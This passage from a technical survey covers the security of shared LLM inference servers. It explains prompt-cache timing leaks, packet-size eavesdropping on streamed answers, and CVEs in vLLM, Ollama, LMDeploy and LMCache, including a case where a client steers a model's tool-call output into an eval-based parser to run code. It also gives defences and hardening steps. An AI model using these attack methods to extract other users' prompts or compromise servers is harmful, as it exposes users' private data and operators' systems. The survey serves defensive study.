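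A cap works without detecting attacks, which matters because detection has been unreliable. One attack on reasoning models evaded detection at least 98% of the time against every detector its designers tested. Dong and colleagues tried to filter out prompts that looked unlike normal text, but the filter blocked too many legitimate ones. The plain-text prompts in Fill and Squeeze would pass such a filter because they read like ordinary requests.

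Token limits don't fully control memory. The 10,000-token answer and the ten answers of 1,000 tokens count the same towards a token limit, but the long answer uses ten times as many token-steps. Wang and colleagues therefore also suggest limiting how much of the KV cache each customer can hold. On the 48 GB card, a limit of 20,000 tokens would prevent a single account from filling the memory, but someone with ten accounts could still fill it, so the quota should apply to the whole organisation or to a payment method. The proposal is sensible, but the researchers didn't test it.

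The closest measured evidence comes from image recognition. Gu and colleagues describe a system in which a small model on a device sends images it is unsure about to a larger model in the cloud. An attacker can alter images so that the device sends far more of them. Limiting requests from each source and giving priority to logged-in customers protected those customers but didn't limit the total load from an attacker with many identities. Adding a limit on all anonymous traffic reduced the response time for the slowest 1% of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the system then refused 52.1% of legitimate anonymous requests, up from 2.8%. A language-model provider that offers free anonymous access might face a similar choice.

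### Fair scheduling

A fair scheduler shares the server among clients when it is busy and lets one client use the spare capacity when it isn't. Sheng and colleagues designed one called the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running total of the tokens processed for each client. Output tokens can count for more than input tokens because they usually take more resources to produce. When there is room for another request, the scheduler picks one from the client with the lowest total. It updates the totals as the model generates each answer, so it doesn't need the answer's length in advance. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises that client's total so that the client can't use credit built up while idle to take over the server.

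For two clients that always have requests waiting, Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service can never exceed:

2 × max(input weight × longest prompt, output weight × tokens that fit in memory)

This limit doesn't grow over time, which is an improvement on serving requests in order of arrival, but it can still be large in the short term. If output tokens count double and the card holds 182,000 tokens, one client could get up to 364,000 more output tokens than the other. At 1,000 output tokens per second, that is about six minutes of the server's entire output.

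The scheduler also doesn't interrupt running requests, so a long answer keeps its memory until it finishes. Wang and colleagues expect fair scheduling to prevent most of the blocking in the queue, but not the slower answers when memory is nearly full. They also warn that a very strict version could starve customers with legitimate long documents. Another option is to let small requests go ahead when the first one in the queue doesn't fit. This would help most customers, but a steady flow of small requests could keep the large one waiting.

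Fairness also depends on what the scheduler counts. *Equinox* (2025) argues that clients with equal token totals can still receive unequal service, and proposes counting the service each user receives separately from the resources they use. The designer also has to decide who counts as one client, because if every account gets an equal share, someone with ten accounts gets ten shares.

### Separate servers

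Quotas and fair scheduling depend on the engine working correctly, so they offer little protection against the bugs that GRIEF found. The client that starved eight others never had more than one request running. Giving each customer a separate engine process, with its own GPU memory and reserved CPU time, would confine this kind of fault to one customer. Separate machines give stronger protection because the processes don't share an operating system. None of these experiments measured the benefit of separation, but all three of GRIEF's main examples depended on requests sharing an engine.

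The main drawback of dedicated servers is cost, because customers can't use each other's spare capacity and the operator needs more GPUs to handle the same peaks. A small dedicated server also has less memory and is easier for its own users to overload. A cheaper compromise is to group customers by risk, for example by keeping new trial accounts on different servers from established customers. Customers whose work is especially sensitive to wrong answers could have their own servers.

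Operators also need tests that don't rely on the server to report an error. A small request sent every minute from outside would have revealed the starvation, because its first token would have arrived late or not at all. Wrong answers are harder to catch. An operator can record the answers to a set of test questions while the server is otherwise idle, then resend the questions regularly and investigate any clear change. This will detect a fault only if it affects one of the test questions. Running a fuzzer such as GRIEF on a test server before each engine upgrade could find some of these faults earlier, particularly if the test server uses the same adapters and cache settings as the live service.

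## Experiments in reading other users' requests from timing and traffic

A shared server can reveal what its customers send even when every answer is correct. If the server caches the start of each prompt for reuse, a customer can tell from a fast answer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening text. An eavesdropper on the network can get clues to a conversation's topic from the size and timing of encrypted packets, without needing an account. Both leaks come from features that work as intended, unlike the wrong answers that GRIEF traced to faulty reuse of cache memory.

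### Fast answers to cached prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as an application's instructions. An engine that still has the KV cache for this text can skip most of the prefill. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that on an A100 GPU running vLLM, the time to first token for cached prompts was 22% of that for uncached ones.

The attacker has to guess the text before testing it. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that a match can still confirm that a supposedly leaked set of instructions is genuine, or that someone is working with a particular document. A match doesn't identify the person who sent the text.

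Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and requested a one-token answer, so the total response time was the time to first token. The researchers collected 250 of these times and 250 for entirely new prompts.

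Response times vary for many reasons, so one fast answer proves little. The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of answers in each group that arrive within a given time and finds the largest gap, D. If 70% of the answers to repeated prompts arrive within 0.3 seconds but only 20% of the others do, the gap at that point is 0.5. Without caching, the probability of a gap at least this large in the expected direction is approximately:

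p ≈ e^(−250D²)

The researchers required a p-value below one in 100 million, which makes false accusations very unlikely. Meeting that threshold takes a gap of just under 0.3.

Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the researchers published their findings.

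A negative result in this test doesn't rule out caching. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits in its responses, but the researchers couldn't detect them from timing.

They also failed to extract unknown prompts piece by piece. One additional cached token changed the response time too little, and each guess also entered the cache, so repeating it would get a fast response whether or not the victim had sent it.

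### Gateways that merge customers' caches

Some customers reach models through a relay such as OpenRouter, which forwards their requests under its own account, so the provider sees many customers as one. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the audit on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept customers' caches separate when called directly, but prompts sent through OpenRouter could hit other customers' cached text. The hit rate was 100% at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. Caches were separate again when customers supplied their own provider keys.

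Fahey detected the cache hits at Groq and OpenAI from the number of cached tokens in the API's response, not from timing. Hiding the speed difference therefore doesn't conceal a cache hit if the response also reports it.

Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and with a shared credential, all five exposed cache hits between customers. On OpenRouter, they found hits between accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace. Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a large relay can't give every customer its own.

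On one live route, Sun and colleagues also recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret they had planted. The secret held 16 bits, equivalent to one choice out of 65,536. This shows that extraction is possible under favourable conditions, but reading an arbitrary private document would be much harder.

### What cache defences cost

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. An operator can do this by mixing a secret value for each customer into the identifiers of cached blocks, so that two customers' blocks never match. Separate caches slow the service more when customers have more text in common. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that separate caches kept 94.5% of the throughput of a shared cache when customers mostly repeated their own text, but only 80.2% when they often used the same documents. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested a model with 14 billion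 parameters and found that cache isolation raised ordinary users' median time to first token by about 45%.

Operators can reduce the overhead of separating customers' caches by sharing the cache for public text, such as a popular coding agent's instructions, and separating customers only where private text begins. Sun and colleagues estimate that this adds 1.7–2.5% overhead compared with full sharing. In Addagada's simulation, this approach kept about 93% of the cache's benefit. A cache hit on the public text can still reveal that someone is using the agent.

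Another approach is to share the whole cache but hold back fast answers until they would have been ready without the cache. The GPU still skips the cached work and can serve other requests in the meantime. Sun and Xiao's system kept about 98% of the shared cache's throughput and added at most 0.25 seconds to the 90th-percentile time to first token. Timing probes scored at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), compared with up to 0.98 without protection.

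Yan and Zhang's system delays answers only after clients have tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text. This keeps most answers fast and makes it difficult to guess a secret piece by piece. However, the first few probes are not delayed, and a single probe may be enough to check whether someone has sent a known document.

No defence can give customers the full benefit of a shared cache without leaking information. Sun and Xiao (2026) prove in *Where the Savings Go* that any benefit a customer can observe from other people's prompts also reveals information about those prompts, so if nothing leaks, only the provider keeps the savings.

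Separate caches for each account also do not protect requests within the same account from each other. Someone with a stolen key can run up the bill and test guesses about the owner's recent prompts. vLLM and SGLang let a client restrict cache reuse further, even to a single request, but that loses the speed benefit of caching.

### Packet sizes in a streamed answer

Encryption adds a roughly constant number of bytes to a message. If a server streams the tokens "You", " may", " have" and " asthma" in separate packets with 200 bytes of overhead each, the packets are 203, 204, 205 and 207 bytes long, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of each token.

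Many sentences fit the same sequence of token lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to pick the likely ones, using the assistant's typical writing style and earlier sentences as clues. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare responded by adding random-length padding to each streamed token.

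In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to recognise a topic without reconstructing the text. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Random extra spaces in the prompts kept caching from affecting the results.

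The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the sequence of packet sizes and the time gaps between packets. One combined many decision trees, one was a neural network that reads a sequence in order, and one was a small pretrained language model that received sizes and times as special tokens. The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 versions of the question and tested them on the other 20.

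The researchers scored each classifier by its average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but four of the 17 scores in its table are below that. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Scores were 82–84% for Google's Gemini models and 71–78% for Amazon's Nova models.

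### False alarms when the topic is rare

Almost half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, which is far from realistic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, they projected 10.5% precision at 50% recall. Out of 1,000,100 conversations, 100 of them on the topic, an eavesdropper would see:

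| | On the topic | On other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 50 | About 427 |

About 427 of the 477 flagged conversations (90%) would be false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly flags only about one in 2,300 ordinary conversations.

A stricter setting flags fewer conversations, and at 20% recall the projected precision was 100% for 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini. The projections are consistent with a test set of about 2,343 ordinary conversations, a fifth of the total, so 100% means no false alarms among those 2,343. By the statistical rule of three, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 in 2,343. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 1,280 false alarms alongside 20 correct ones, and precision would be 1.5%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same work, also cautions that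 the precision figures are projections limited by the test data.

Real traffic could make the eavesdropper's task harder, because questions about tax law or banking rules are probably easier to confuse with money laundering than random questions from Quora are. But an eavesdropper who sees many conversations from one person can wait until the classifier flags several of them before acting, and the classifiers improved with more training data.

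iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice. That is weak reassurance, because an eavesdropper who only records traffic leaves no trace on the provider's servers.

### Leaks from speculative decoding

Hiding each token's length doesn't always hide how many tokens arrive together. In speculative decoding, a small model or another method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one step. Correct guesses arrive together in a larger packet, while a wrong guess leaves only one token to send. Predictable passages therefore produce more large packets than difficult ones.

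In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Their classifier identified which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked 77.6% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. When they made the model's answers more random, accuracy fell to 24%. In local tests of three other speculation methods, rephrasing the questions cut the best accuracy to between about 19% and 40%. The attack therefore works best on a service with a short list of standard questions.

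One of those methods takes its guesses from a store of existing text, and correct guesses reveal what the store contains. A malicious user could extract the store's contents at more than 25 tokens per second. Wei and colleagues recommend using only public or anonymised text in such a store.

### Padding and grouping

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random-length text to each streamed piece of a response, and Mistral did something similar. Several other providers declined to act or didn't reply.

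It is less clear which of OpenAI's services add padding. *NetEcho* (2025) describes the padding as limited to web chat, while McDonald and Bar Or cite a change to OpenAI's Python library, which API customers use. Customers can check by looking for the extra field in a streamed response.

The main defences have these measured effects and costs:

| Defence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Topic classifier's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini | 5 to 8.7 times as much text data in Wei and colleagues' tests |
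| Sending five tokens at a time | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and much further on most other models tested | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding fake packets | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Padding every piece to 1,024 bytes | Speculative-decoding attack fell to the level of guessing | 230 times as much text data |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical, although a score of 92.9% still looks high. Projections for rare topics partly support this assessment. A model that scored 93.4% without padding had a projected precision of only 1.5% at 20% recall, but its projected precision at 5% recall was still 100%.

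The 230-fold figure also overstates the increase, because Wei and colleagues counted only the text, at a few bytes per token, and not the formatting around it. An answer sent in 1,000 pieces of 1,024 bytes takes about one megabyte, which is small for a home connection but becomes a large total for a provider with millions of users.

An eavesdropper can still see the timing and number of fixed-size pieces. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the task about 85% of the time. Without using packet sizes or data volume, it was right 54–59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The eavesdropper in these tests knew all the possible tasks and had examples of each, so the results don't show how easily someone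 could find a rare task in ordinary traffic.

### Exposure by call type

Microsoft advises users worried about eavesdropping to choose non-streaming calls. This removes the detailed pattern, but an eavesdropper can still measure the total size of the answer and how long it took. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work showing that response time can reveal the number of tokens in an answer, and sometimes the language of a translation.

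Pouryousef and colleagues give a rough idea of how much non-streaming calls help. They trained classifiers to sort single conversations into six categories, such as coding or summarising, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. The classifiers were right 67% of the time when given the full pattern of the streamed response and 37% when given only its total volume. Given only the size of the user's request, which remains visible however the server returns the answer, they were right 52% of the time.

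| Call type | What an eavesdropper can measure | What a customer can learn from a shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming call | Prompt size; size and timing of each piece of the answer | A cache hit, from the time to first token |
| Ordinary synchronous call | Prompt size; total size and response time | A cache hit, from the total time of a one-token answer |
| Asynchronous job | Prompt size; result size; approximate finishing time if the client polls often or receives a callback | Little from timing if the queue is long, but a reported count of cached tokens still reveals a hit |
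| Batch job | Total size of the upload and of the results | As for an asynchronous job |

Streaming a background job exposes the same traffic pattern as any other stream. A batch reveals the least to an eavesdropper because one upload combines the sizes of many prompts, but a batch with only one request loses this advantage.

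## Vulnerabilities found by auditing model-serving software

A programming flaw in model-serving software can expose a customer's text or let an attacker run commands on the server, whereas cache timing and packet sizes give only hints about the text. Researchers find such flaws by reading source code, comparing projects and sending malformed data to test servers. An audit can prove that a flaw exists, but it can't show how many operators run the affected version or whether anyone has attacked them.

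In most of these flaws, part of the server trusts data that an outsider can supply. The data may arrive through an internal socket, a management endpoint, a model file or a link to an image. It can also come from the model, because clients influence its output.

### Internal sockets that unpickle messages

A large model often runs as several processes on different machines, which exchange messages over network sockets. Clients have no reason to use these sockets, so developers often leave out the credential check. Many engines also encoded the messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for converting objects to bytes and back. A pickled message can name a function for the receiver to call while it rebuilds the object, so decoding a stranger's message can run the stranger's code, a flaw known as unsafe deserialisation.

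Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company's researchers found this flaw in one project after another. In 2024 they were reading the code of Llama Stack, Meta's framework for applications that use its models. They noticed a convenience function from ZeroMQ, a messaging library, that unpickles whatever arrives. They then searched other engines and found nearly identical code:

| Software | Identifier | Fixed | Repair |
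|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A newer engine design without the flaw became the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | The receiver checks a code computed with a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | MessagePack replaced pickle |

JSON and plain MessagePack carry text, numbers and lists, and decoding them doesn't call functions that the sender chose. NVIDIA's fix blocks senders who don't have the key, but an attacker who stole the key from one machine might still be able to run code on the others.

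The flaw spread partly through direct copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's code, but Oligo's examples of copying start with vLLM. Oligo found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack first, but that doesn't show that vLLM's developers copied it. Separate teams could easily have chosen the same function, since its documentation barely mentioned the danger. When Oligo published its report, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had not been fixed.

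The pattern recurred in 2026. In April, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, described it in KTransformers, another inference engine. In August it appeared in LMDeploy, an engine for language and vision models. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy checked that each message had the expected type only after pickle had rebuilt the object, by which time any hostile code had already run.

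LMDeploy's developers switched to JSON in version 0.16.0. *CVE-2026-76850*, an analysis of the repair, explains that requiring a login on the socket would not have been enough, because an outside request could determine which machine the engine connected to. The engine would have logged in to the attacker's machine and then trusted its messages.

LMCache, which lets several engine processes share KV-cache data, had a similar flaw (CVE-2026-105192). Yuval Moravchick of the security company JFrog found it, and JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026, before a fixed version existed. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the cache server unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type. By default, only programs on the same machine could connect, but the project's own Kubernetes example made the server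 listen on every network interface. The project's official containers also ran the server as root, the account with full privileges.

LMCache has been patched in version 0.5.6, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which was published on 16 October and reproduces the public advisory. The new version replaces pickle with a restricted MessagePack format and limits network exposure. Upgrading may not change settings that operators copied from the old Kubernetes example, so those are also worth checking.

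An open socket can be dangerous even when the server doesn't use pickle. llama.cpp, a popular engine written in C and C++, has a server that lets other machines run part of a model's computation on its hardware. According to an official record from 26 November 2026, reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an unauthenticated sender could make this server write to the wrong part of memory and perhaps run code. The flaw affects builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658. On the same day, OffSeq reported that a stranger could exhaust the memory of LMDeploy's proxy through an endpoint that prepares connections between servers.

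Setting a private address doesn't always keep a socket private. vLLM passed such an address to TCPStore, a PyTorch component that helps processes coordinate. According to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*, TCPStore used the address only for outgoing connections and listened on every interface. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround.

### Endpoints that manage models

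Many inference engines have endpoints for loading, importing or deleting models. These endpoints are convenient for administrators, but they give callers far more power than an endpoint that only answers prompts.

NVIDIA's Triton had a path traversal flaw in its endpoint for loading models (CVE-2023-31036), which NVIDIA has since fixed. If an operator had turned on a non-default setting that let clients load models on request, a client could supply a path that led outside the model directory and overwrite other files. This could lead to code execution if an attacker replaced a file that the server later ran.

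Ollama, a popular program for running open models, had four similar flaws in how it exchanged models with online registries. *LIMA*, a study by Sen, Longoria and Liu of vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, describes how malformed identifiers or archives let attackers read, write or delete files on the server. An attacker could also redirect Ollama's registry login and steal its access token.

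The study also found a new flaw in LocalAI, which runs models from several engines behind one API. An imported model configuration could name a program for LocalAI to start as an external tool. LocalAI checked that the configuration was well formed but not which program it named. By default, LocalAI required no API key and ran as root in its container, so anyone who could reach it could run commands there with full privileges. The researchers reported the flaw to the developers, who had not fixed it when the paper was written.

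LocalAI's data format was safe to decode, but LocalAI then used one field as a command, so replacing pickle would not have helped. The server needs a list of permitted programs, or an import function that can't start programs.

### Model files with false headers

An engine has to interpret a model file before it can use the weights. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, begins with a header that gives the number of entries, the length of each piece of text and the shape of each table of weights. The engine uses these numbers to reserve memory and determine how much to read.

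Suppose the header describes a table of 10 rows and 10 columns, but the file contains only 20 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, an engine that relies on the header without checking it reads 200 bytes when the table holds only 40. The other 160 come from whatever is next in memory.

Ollama had this flaw (CVE-2026-7482) in the code that converts weights to a different precision. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes how the company's researchers traced an uploaded file through that code and found no check of the declared shape against the actual data. Ollama is written mostly in Go, which normally stops a program that reads past the end of its data, but the conversion code bypassed this protection.

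Ollama then saved the stray memory as part of the new model, and its upload feature could send that model to an outside server. Neither step required a login. The memory could contain other users' prompts, applications' hidden instructions and API keys. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw. The patch compares the declared number of values with the data available before converting anything.

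Cyera says Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, while OSV says it accepts only local connections until the operator changes a setting. They may be describing different ways of installing it. Operators can check their own servers to see which address Ollama listens on.

False headers are a common problem. Sen and colleagues found the same kinds of error in several engines, though the consequences depended on the programming language. The errors could corrupt memory in llama.cpp, while in Ollama they usually crashed the server. The researchers also tested LocalAI for an old llama.cpp flaw, in which the parser did not check the declared number of metadata entries. LocalAI used a separate parser in a different language, but it lacked the same check and ran out of memory.

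Some model files also include a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the layout the model expects. llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, ran these templates without restrictions (CVE-2024-34359), so a downloaded model could run commands. The fix runs the template in a sandbox that limits what it can do.

Older PyTorch weight files use pickle, so loading one can also run code. PyTorch offers a restricted mode that loads only weights, but Sen and colleagues note that attackers could bypass it before version 2.6.0. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a JSON description.

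Hugging Face and other sites that host models scan them for unsafe formats and signs of malicious code. A GGUF file with a false header may have neither, so a clean scan doesn't show that an engine can load the file safely.

### Image links that reach internal addresses

APIs for models that accept images often let a client send a link instead of the image. The server then downloads the image, which creates the same risk of server-side request forgery as sending callbacks to an address the client chose.

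Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found that LMDeploy's image loader downloaded from any web address without checking whether the address belonged to an internal network (CVE-2026-33626). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), the server could reach a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a machine can obtain temporary credentials for its cloud account. LMDeploy also listened on all network interfaces by default and had API keys turned off. Version 0.12.3 fixes the flaw.

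The advisory's demonstration does not establish the full impact that the advisory describes. The researcher called the image loader directly and showed that it contacted a test server on the same machine. The test did not obtain real cloud credentials, and an image loader might reject a text reply before the client could see it. An attacker can still use forged requests to find out which internal systems exist, and to trigger actions on systems that act as soon as they receive a request.

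The advisory suggests rejecting private addresses, but attackers could still bypass this check by using a redirect or a hostname that resolves to a different address after the check. Callback checks are vulnerable to the same two bypasses. Operators can avoid most of the problem by requiring clients to upload images.

### Parsers of the model's output

Many applications let a model use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. The model writes the tool's name and arguments in a set format, and a parser in the inference engine turns this text into data for the application. A client can influence the text through the prompt.

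In 2025, vLLM's tool-call parser for the Qwen3-Coder model could run part of the model's output as Python code (CVE-2025-9141). When the parser didn't recognise an argument's type, it passed the argument to Python's `eval` function, which executes any expression it receives. A client who got the model to write code as an argument could therefore run that code on the server. The flaw affected only servers where the operator had turned on tool calls and selected this parser. vLLM fixed it in version 0.10.1.1.

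A credential check would not have stopped a paying client from exploiting this flaw. Training the model to refuse such requests would also have been a weak defence, because clients can phrase the same request in many ways. A parser should accept only plain values such as text and numbers.

Parsers can also fail without running code. Sen and colleagues list two flaws in vLLM's tool-call parsers that involve regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. On certain inputs, Python's matcher tries so many ways to fit the pattern that its running time grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a short model response can occupy a CPU for a long time.

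Clients can often also specify an answer's format, for example by supplying a schema that describes the fields it must contain. The engine compiles the schema into rules that limit which tokens the model can choose. In three vLLM flaws, an invalid schema or pattern crashed the compiler. In two others, the engine cached every compiled schema with no limit on the cache's total size, so a client could fill its memory or disk by sending many different schemas. Caps on schema size, nesting and cache size would prevent most of these failures.

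Security features need the same checks, including the field vLLM uses to keep customers' caches apart. The Hacker News describes another vLLM flaw (CVE-2026-105756), in which a malformed value in that field could crash the engine. The flaw affected servers connected to LMCache's separate cache server, and vLLM fixed it in version 0.30.0.

### Broader studies of engine bugs

Sen and colleagues collected 60 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in the four engines they studied and sorted them by cause:

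| Type of flaw | llama.cpp | vLLM | Ollama | LocalAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | 12 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Weak checks on API requests | 0 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Unsafe deserialisation between processes | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Exposed network services | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Shared-cache flaws | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Web-interface flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 60 |

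The paper reports that 25 of the flaws (42%) involve malicious model files. Of these, 23 are in llama.cpp and Ollama and only 2 are in vLLM, which has 25 flaws in total. vLLM operators therefore have more reason to start with API inputs and internal sockets.

The totals don't show which engine is safest, because researchers find more flaws in software they examine more closely, and some developers fix flaws without publishing a CVE. vLLM also has features that the other engines lack, such as caches shared between customers.

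The researchers then built a scanner that sends malformed files and requests to a running engine. In 33 tests, which took about four minutes, it found seven new flaws and 13 known ones. The paper describes the tested versions as the latest stable releases, but the version of vLLM was 0.8.3, from spring 2025. Nine of the 13 known flaws were in that version, so they show the risk of running old software more than they show that vLLM's developers failed to fix flaws. The other four were in much newer versions of Ollama and LocalAI.

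The scanner mainly looks for crashes, so it misses many serious bugs. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 929 bugs from five engines, and more than 35% showed up as something other than a crash. Most of these were ordinary bugs, not known security flaws. But GRIEF's tests showed that a server can also return wrong answers or leak data while it appears healthy, which a scanner would miss if it only checked whether the engine was still running.

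### Severity scores and actual attacks

CVSS, the usual severity score, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage this could cause. It does not measure the probability of an attack, and different organisations can score the same flaw differently. OSV lists the Ollama memory leak at 8.8, Cyera gives it 9.1, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* gives 9.3. The scores may differ partly because they use different versions of CVSS.

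A score can also depend on the operator's settings. JFrog's score of 9.8 for LMCache applies when other machines can reach the cache server. If the server accepts only local connections, an attacker first needs access to the machine it runs on.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. At that rate, attackers would exploit, on average, fewer than one of the 60 flaws in the LIMA study, although the researchers list 41 of them as high or critical.

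That calculation probably understates the risk for an exposed model server. The 1.4% averages over all kinds of software and counts only attacks that someone noticed. Attackers prefer flaws they can exploit with one message over flaws that require a login or a victim's help. The US cybersecurity agency CISA labelled LMDeploy's pickle flaw as easy to automate and able to give an attacker total control, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026).

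The same record lists the flaw's exploitation status on 20 August 2026 as "poc" (proof of concept). MITRE's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) lists the same status for LMDeploy's image-link flaw on 21 April. These labels describe what CISA knew on those dates and don't rule out attacks before or since. Honeypots give better evidence of how soon attackers try a new flaw.

Operators therefore shouldn't rank repairs by severity score alone. A flaw scored 7.5 on a public endpoint may be more urgent than one scored 9.8 on a socket that only local programs can reach. The second flaw still needs fixing, because an attacker who gets into the machine another way could use it to gain more privileges.

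### Hardening the server process

The most useful first step is to keep internal ports private. Operators should check which addresses each process is listening on, since TCPStore ignored its configured address. Another of vLLM's internal sockets used a random port, so a firewall rule for one port number would not have covered it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* instead advises operators to allow connections only from the other vLLM machines. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but a compromised machine in the group could still attack the rest.

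To protect management endpoints, the gateway can forward only the paths that clients use for inference and refuse everything else, including requests to import or upload models. This is safer than blocking dangerous paths one by one, because a software update may add new ones. Administrators can manage models over a private connection with their own credentials.

Developers should replace pickle with a format that can't run code, such as JSON, MessagePack or Protocol Buffers, and use safetensors for weights. They also have to check the format's extensions. LMCache's old format was based on MessagePack, but one of its extensions passed data to pickle. Developers also need size limits, because data in a safe format can still contain false lengths.

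Restricting outbound traffic limits the damage when another defence fails. An inference engine seldom needs to contact arbitrary internet addresses once it has its model. Blocking such connections would have stopped attackers from using the Ollama flaw to upload stolen memory to their own server, and blocking access to the cloud metadata service would have stopped LMDeploy's image loader from fetching credentials. If clients need to send image links, a separate program with no access to internal systems can download the images.

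Least privilege means giving a process only the access it needs. The engine shouldn't run as root, and it should be able to write only to the directories it uses. The Ollama flaw could have exposed API keys for other services held in the engine's memory or environment variables, so those keys are safer stored elsewhere. Operators can test new model files in an isolated container with no network access. These measures don't protect prompts during processing, because the prompts must be in the engine's memory for it to answer them.

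To patch quickly, operators need to know that a fix matters. Cyera reported the Ollama flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. The researcher warned that users might not hurry to install it unless Ollama labelled it as a security patch. The CVE appeared only on 1 May, partly because MITRE, which runs the CVE system, left a request unanswered for weeks. Until then, attackers could study the code change, while operators who relied on CVE alerts received no warning.

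Publishing a fix also carries a risk. LiteLLM (2026), whose software is a gateway to many models, argues that AI agents can use a public patch to design an attack before users have upgraded. It plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws early through a private registry. This helps users with early access, but everyone else stays exposed for longer, and the fix may leak. Either way, operators need to be able to upgrade in hours instead of weeks, with a quick test and a way to return to the previous version.

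Operators also need a list of the components inside each server. An operator who follows only vLLM's announcements could miss a flaw in LMCache or PyTorch. LocalAI's faulty file parser also came from another project.

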